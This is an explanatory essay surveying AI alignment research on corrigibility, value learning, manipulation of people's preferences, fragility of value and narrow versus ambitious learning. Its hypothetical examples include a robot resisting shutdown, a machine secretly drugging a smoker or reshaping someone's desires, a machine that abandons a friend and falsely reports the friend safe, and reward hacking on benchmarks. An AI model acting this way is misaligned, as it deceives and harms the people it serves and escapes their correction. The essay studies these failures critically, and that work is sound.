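*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) shows how uncertainty about what people want can give a machine a reason to accept an order to shut down. Suppose a plan is equally likely to gain or lose 10 points, and a person who can stop it judges correctly 80% of the time. Going ahead gains 0 points on average, while letting the person decide gains 3. But if the machine is 95% sure that the plan is good, going ahead gains 9 points on average and letting the person decide gains only 7.5. The more confident machine therefore has no reason to defer, and a capable learner will often be confident.

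That is fine if the confidence is justified, but a programming error can produce it too. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the operator knows which. In one case in ten, a sign error makes the robot calculate the −50 as +54. The faulty robot then calculates that the risky action is worth at least 2 whatever the operator knows, so no order, including an order to shut down, can stop it from taking that action. It loses 50 points in 5% of all cases, which lowers the overall average by 2.5, more than the remaining cases can add to it.

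If the programmers instead build in a button that always shuts the robot down, the operator can order the safe action and stop any robot that disobeys. This has an average value of 0.9. But it fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the button works. Carey considers rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown. A large reward makes even a healthy robot shut itself down. A reward equal to what the robot would otherwise have received works if avoiding the button leaves it worse off, but fails if avoiding the button brings even a trivial benefit, such as spare parts.

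Carey concludes that value learning can't replace a working off switch, not that it is useless. A small module that engineers can verify is easier to trust than a whole model of human values, and people will most need the switch when that model is wrong.

### When the learner gains by changing the person

A machine can satisfy someone's desires by helping them get what they want or by making them want something easier to provide. Armstrong and Mindermann call the second *overriding* a person's reward function, and their examples include manipulative advertising, drugs and forced brain surgery. They point out that a system might already show people manipulative adverts and then infer from their purchases that they really like the products.

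Suppose a machine will look after someone for 1,000 steps and can earn at most 1 point per step. The person's existing values are hard to satisfy, so respecting them earns 10 points in total. The machine could instead give the person an overwhelming desire to look at a blank wall, which it can satisfy at every step. That life is worth 2 points by the person's original values.

The machine is 99% sure that the original values are the right ones. It gives the remaining 1% to the hypothesis that whatever the person wants after the change counts as well. The person's behaviour can't rule this out, since a person with the new desire really does seek out blank walls. If the hypothesis is right, the wall is worth 1,000 points, so

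value of changing the person = 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 11.98

This is more than 10, so the machine changes the person even though it is almost certain that this harms them. It can choose which desire to induce, and will look for one that is very easy to satisfy.

The machine would leave the person alone if it gave the hypothesis a probability below about 0.8%. It might also use a different rule for making decisions:

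| Rule | Respect the person | Change the person | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average value | 10 | 11.98 | Change |
| Best worst case | 10 | 2 | Respect |
| Smallest possible regret | 990 | 8 | Change |
| Highest average share of the best possible result | 99% | 21% | Respect |

The worst-case planning used in inverse reward design would protect this person, but minimising the largest possible regret would not. The last rule stops a hypothesis from gaining influence just because its rewards are easy to collect. It works here because the hypothesis is unlikely, and would fail if the machine came to find it plausible.

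Designers could also exclude desires that the machine has caused. But people acquire good desires through other people's influence, for example when a friend persuades someone to learn the piano. Soares notes that the machine can't avoid affecting people, because even a question affects the person who answers it.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes ranking safety objectives above the task. It proves that no single reward function can make a machine fully open to correction in every environment where the machine can either shut down or permanently replace its rewards with a larger constant. With ranked objectives, the machine considers the task only after it has met the safety requirements, so even a 1,000-point reward wouldn't justify changing the person. Someone still has to define which kind of influence is forbidden. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding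 as putting a person in a situation where their behaviour leads to high regret by their own values. By this definition, a machine also overrides someone if it could make them perfectly rational but doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism doesn't yet capture ideas like mental integrity or self-determination.

When a person is irrational, the machine can gain from interfering even if it is certain of the right values. If the smoker's lapses reduce the value of their life from 10 to 6, a machine could raise it back to 10 by secretly putting a drug in their water to stop the craving. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as the darker side of the argument for disobedient robots, because a machine that served people's preferences best "would take control away from an irrational human". The smoker may well object to being drugged, but the objection protects them only if the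 learner includes it among their values and gives it enough weight.

A superintelligent learner can also override people through argument. Soares considers a machine that looks for moral arguments its operators would accept, perhaps to work out their idealised preferences. Among people, an argument that persuades clever sceptics is often valid. A superintelligent search for persuasive arguments might instead find ones that cause religious conversions or psychotic breakdowns. Asking people whether such an argument is valid would not test its validity, because they would say yes to a sufficiently persuasive argument even if it were invalid.

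A machine could also deceive people about the results without changing their values. In another of Soares' examples, an operator asks a machine to take a friend into hiding. The machine abandons the friend somewhere dangerous, reports that the friend is safe, and uses the savings to improve the operator's life. The operator is pleased, so a learner that judged outcomes only by what the operator sees would count this as a success.

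### Small errors pursued hard

Even without manipulation, a machine can do great harm by pursuing values that are only slightly wrong. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask how accurate a machine's values have to be before it is safe to optimise them without limit. They call a machine's values *catastrophic* if pursuing them ever more powerfully drives human value to its lowest possible level, whatever the starting point and method of optimisation.

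In one of their examples, a machine controls two railway switches as two trains approach:

| What the trains do | Value to people | Value to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The machine is right about three of the four outcomes. To see how the harm depends on power, suppose the four outcomes start out equally likely and the machine makes each one more likely in proportion to exp(k × its value to the machine), where k is the machine's power. This gives the following average value to people:

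| Power k | With the correct values | With the one error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

At low power, the error costs little. At high power, it decides almost everything, because the machine concentrates on the outcome it overrates.

Cross and colleagues prove three main results of this kind. The first covers worlds with finitely many states, where every value lies between 0 and 1 and people value some states more than others. If people value no state at exactly 1, a machine with catastrophic values can pass any test that allows at least one error. For example, ten switches have 1,024 possible settings, and a machine that was right about 99.9% of them could still be wrong about the worst one. If people value some states at exactly 1 and use at least three different values overall, the machine's values must be wrong about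 all of those states and at least one other before they can be catastrophic.

The second result covers continuous worlds, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Here values change smoothly from state to state and range from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. Testers sample states at random and require the machine to be nearly right almost everywhere. Catastrophic values can meet this requirement, however strict it is. The main step in the proof adds a thin spike to the correct values at the worst state. Random sampling will almost never hit a narrow enough spike, but a sufficiently powerful optimiser will find it.

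In the third setting, the machine cares about everything people care about but may weigh those things differently. Suppose a restaurant's machine has a fixed budget and values both the number of meals it serves and its customers' satisfaction. Cross and colleagues prove that, depending on how it weighs the two, the machine can end up at any combination where it can't increase one without reducing the other. The outcome can therefore be as bad for people as the worst of these combinations, which might be a huge number of meals that nobody enjoys. The result assumes that the possible combinations are bounded and that more of each thing is always better.

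The strongest reason for doubt is that all three theorems show only that bad values can pass a test, not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe the values with the thin spike as not particularly natural. If training favours simple functions, it may rarely produce anything like that spike. They add that what counts as simple depends on the programming language used to measure it, which is the same difficulty Armstrong and Mindermann had with Occam's razor.

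*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies machines whose goals leave out some of what people value, and gives conditions under which pursuing any such goal indefinitely makes things arbitrarily bad. Neth replies in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this happens only if the neglected things can get bad enough. In one of his examples, the true value is happiness plus beauty, and neither can fall below 0. A machine that maximises happiness alone ends up with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. This is worse than a starting point of 3 units of each, which total 6, but slightly better than 2 units of each, which total 4. The 2021 paper's conditions also exclude any scale of value that has a lowest point, although optimising an incomplete goal can clearly do harm on such a scale too.

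If Neth's objection is right, a machine that optimises a flawed goal is still dangerous, but the danger depends on what people already have. The machine might improve a terrible situation and ruin a good one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found that people do better if they can keep updating the machine's goal, but they can do this only while the machine lets them.

Milder versions of the problem are already common. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes AI systems that learn unintended ways to score well on user ratings, benchmarks and software tests.

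One remedy is to optimise less. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as *quantilizers*, which choose at random from the best few per cent of options instead of always taking the top one. In a railway yard with 1,024 settings, a machine that picked from its top 10% would choose among about 102. If one of those caused a crash, the risk would be about 1% per choice, whereas a maximiser that mistakenly ranked that setting first would cause the crash every time. But 1% is far too high for a decision that a railway makes every hour, and a quantilizer also gives up some of the exceptional plans that make a superintelligent machine useful.

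### When the learner's concepts differ from ours

People value things like health, friendship and freedom, but a far more capable learner may describe the world in terms that don't include them. Soares illustrates the difficulty with a machine whose only goal is to make diamond. Its programmers define diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms, and write a tool that finds these atoms in the machine's picture of the world. The machine then discovers nuclear physics, and its new picture contains protons, neutrons and electrons instead of atoms. The tool no longer finds any carbon, so the machine is indifferent between almost all outcomes. Its actions now depend on the tiny probability that indivisible carbon atoms exist somewhere.

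A person can immediately recognise a nucleus with six protons as carbon, but translating "the smoker decided freely" into a description of brain cells is much harder, and people disagree about what the phrase means even in ordinary language. The operator is also part of the world that the learner models. Soares notes that a learner may at first model its operator as a simple reward function and later as a fuzzy, changing collection of cells. It then has to find the operator's values in that collection.

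Differences in concepts can also look like differences in values. Suppose a smoker buys "natural" cigarettes because they think natural things are healthy. The learner knows the chemistry and doesn't use the category "natural". If it assumes the smoker plans with the same concepts it does, it may infer a taste for whatever chemicals distinguish that brand. The learner can recognise the smoker's mistake only if its model of the smoker's errors includes the concepts the smoker uses.

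The learner could keep the person's values in the person's own terms and translate each possible future into them:

value of a future = sum of (probability that a human description fits it × value of that description)

Suppose the learner thinks there is a 70% chance that a future fits "the smoker freely chose to quit", worth 10, and a 30% chance that it fits "someone manipulated the smoker", worth −10. The future's expected value is then 4. A powerful optimiser would search for futures that score well under this translation into human concepts, including futures where the translation is wrong. Those are likely to be unlike anything people had in mind when they formed the concepts.

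A more cautious machine could judge plans solely by the consequences the person would expect. It would still be useful for problems where an answer is hard to find but easy to check, such as a timetable with hundreds of constraints. However, it would not use its better understanding of consequences. If the smoker thought that natural cigarettes were harmless, it would recommend them.

### Ambitious and narrow value learning

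These difficulties are worst for a machine that tries to learn everything people value and then acts on the result without further guidance. Christiano calls this *ambitious* value learning. The machine must know what people would want in situations nobody has faced, including their views on which kinds of creature matter and how many people there should be. *Narrow* value learning aims only to find out what people are trying to do now and help them do it. A narrow learner would help someone fill in a job application, or find a job, without working out what makes a life go well.

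The narrow approach looks much easier, and existing methods such as inverse reinforcement learning already do some of it. Christiano argues that it could achieve more than it seems to. People have clear aims that are useful whatever else they want, such as gaining resources, understanding the world and staying in control of their machines. A very capable machine could use its full ability to pursue these aims and leave people in control of the resources. It could also help people think by correcting slips in their reasoning, without knowing what they will conclude. With this help, people might make and carry out very sophisticated plans of their own.

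Narrow learning also makes mistakes easier to correct. If a machine fetches a pack of cigarettes the smoker didn't want, the harm is limited, and the smoker can give it new instructions in the morning. But a machine that infers what the smoker wants from life might act on a wrong answer for years.

Christiano also gives the main opposing argument. A sufficiently clever machine will make much better long-term plans than people can, and eventually people will want to use those plans. People who can't follow the reasons for a plan can't check it step by step, and a machine that has learned only their immediate aims can't check it for them.

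A narrow learner may also fail to notice when an aim has stopped making sense. Suppose it learns that someone wants dollars, so it sells their house just before the dollar collapses. The person wanted dollars only for what they could buy. The learner could ask for guidance whenever circumstances change, but it has to recognise that a change matters, and the person may be asleep. To judge what a resource is worth in a new situation, the learner probably needs at least a rough idea of what the resource is for.

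*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly things can turn out when a learner mistakes a means for an end. In a version of the paper's example with invented numbers, someone works for about 100 days, packs a suitcase, spends a day at the beach and starts again. The beach is worth 100, packing −1 and work 0, so the person averages about 0.97 a day. People who are packing look forward to the beach, so a learner might mistakenly give packing a value of 5. It would then value the full cycle at about 1.03 a day and packing every day at 5, so it would pack for ever. The person would get −1 a day and never reach the beach.

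Marklund and colleagues prove that in their simple three-state example, any fixed degree of confusion between means and ends, however slight, leads to the worst possible average reward once the final reward is large enough and the wait for it long enough. They also show that a common way of learning from people's comparisons can cause this confusion, because people judge a situation partly by what they expect to come next. The theorem covers only this example, though they expect similar trouble wherever the best moments are rare and the steps towards them are unpleasant but easy to repeat.

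A narrow learner could avoid some of these mistakes by learning roughly what people ultimately want, for example that they would rather be happy than suffer and don't want to die. It could use this rough picture to interpret their immediate aims, without treating it as something to maximise. People do much the same when they help one another. An assistant who books a flight for a manager knows that the manager wants to arrive alive, but doesn't try to run the manager's life.

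Leaving the larger questions to people assumes they will answer them well. Perhaps human deliberation is fairly safe only because people have limited power to change themselves. Someone might want to become permanently certain that God exists before thinking further. At present they can't, so they may later decide the wish was a bad idea. A capable machine that helped people with whatever they wanted now might grant the wish and end the deliberation.

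The narrow approach also requires normative assumptions. A machine that helps only with what someone wants now still has to decide whether the smoker's breakfast-time resolution to quit counts as a current want.
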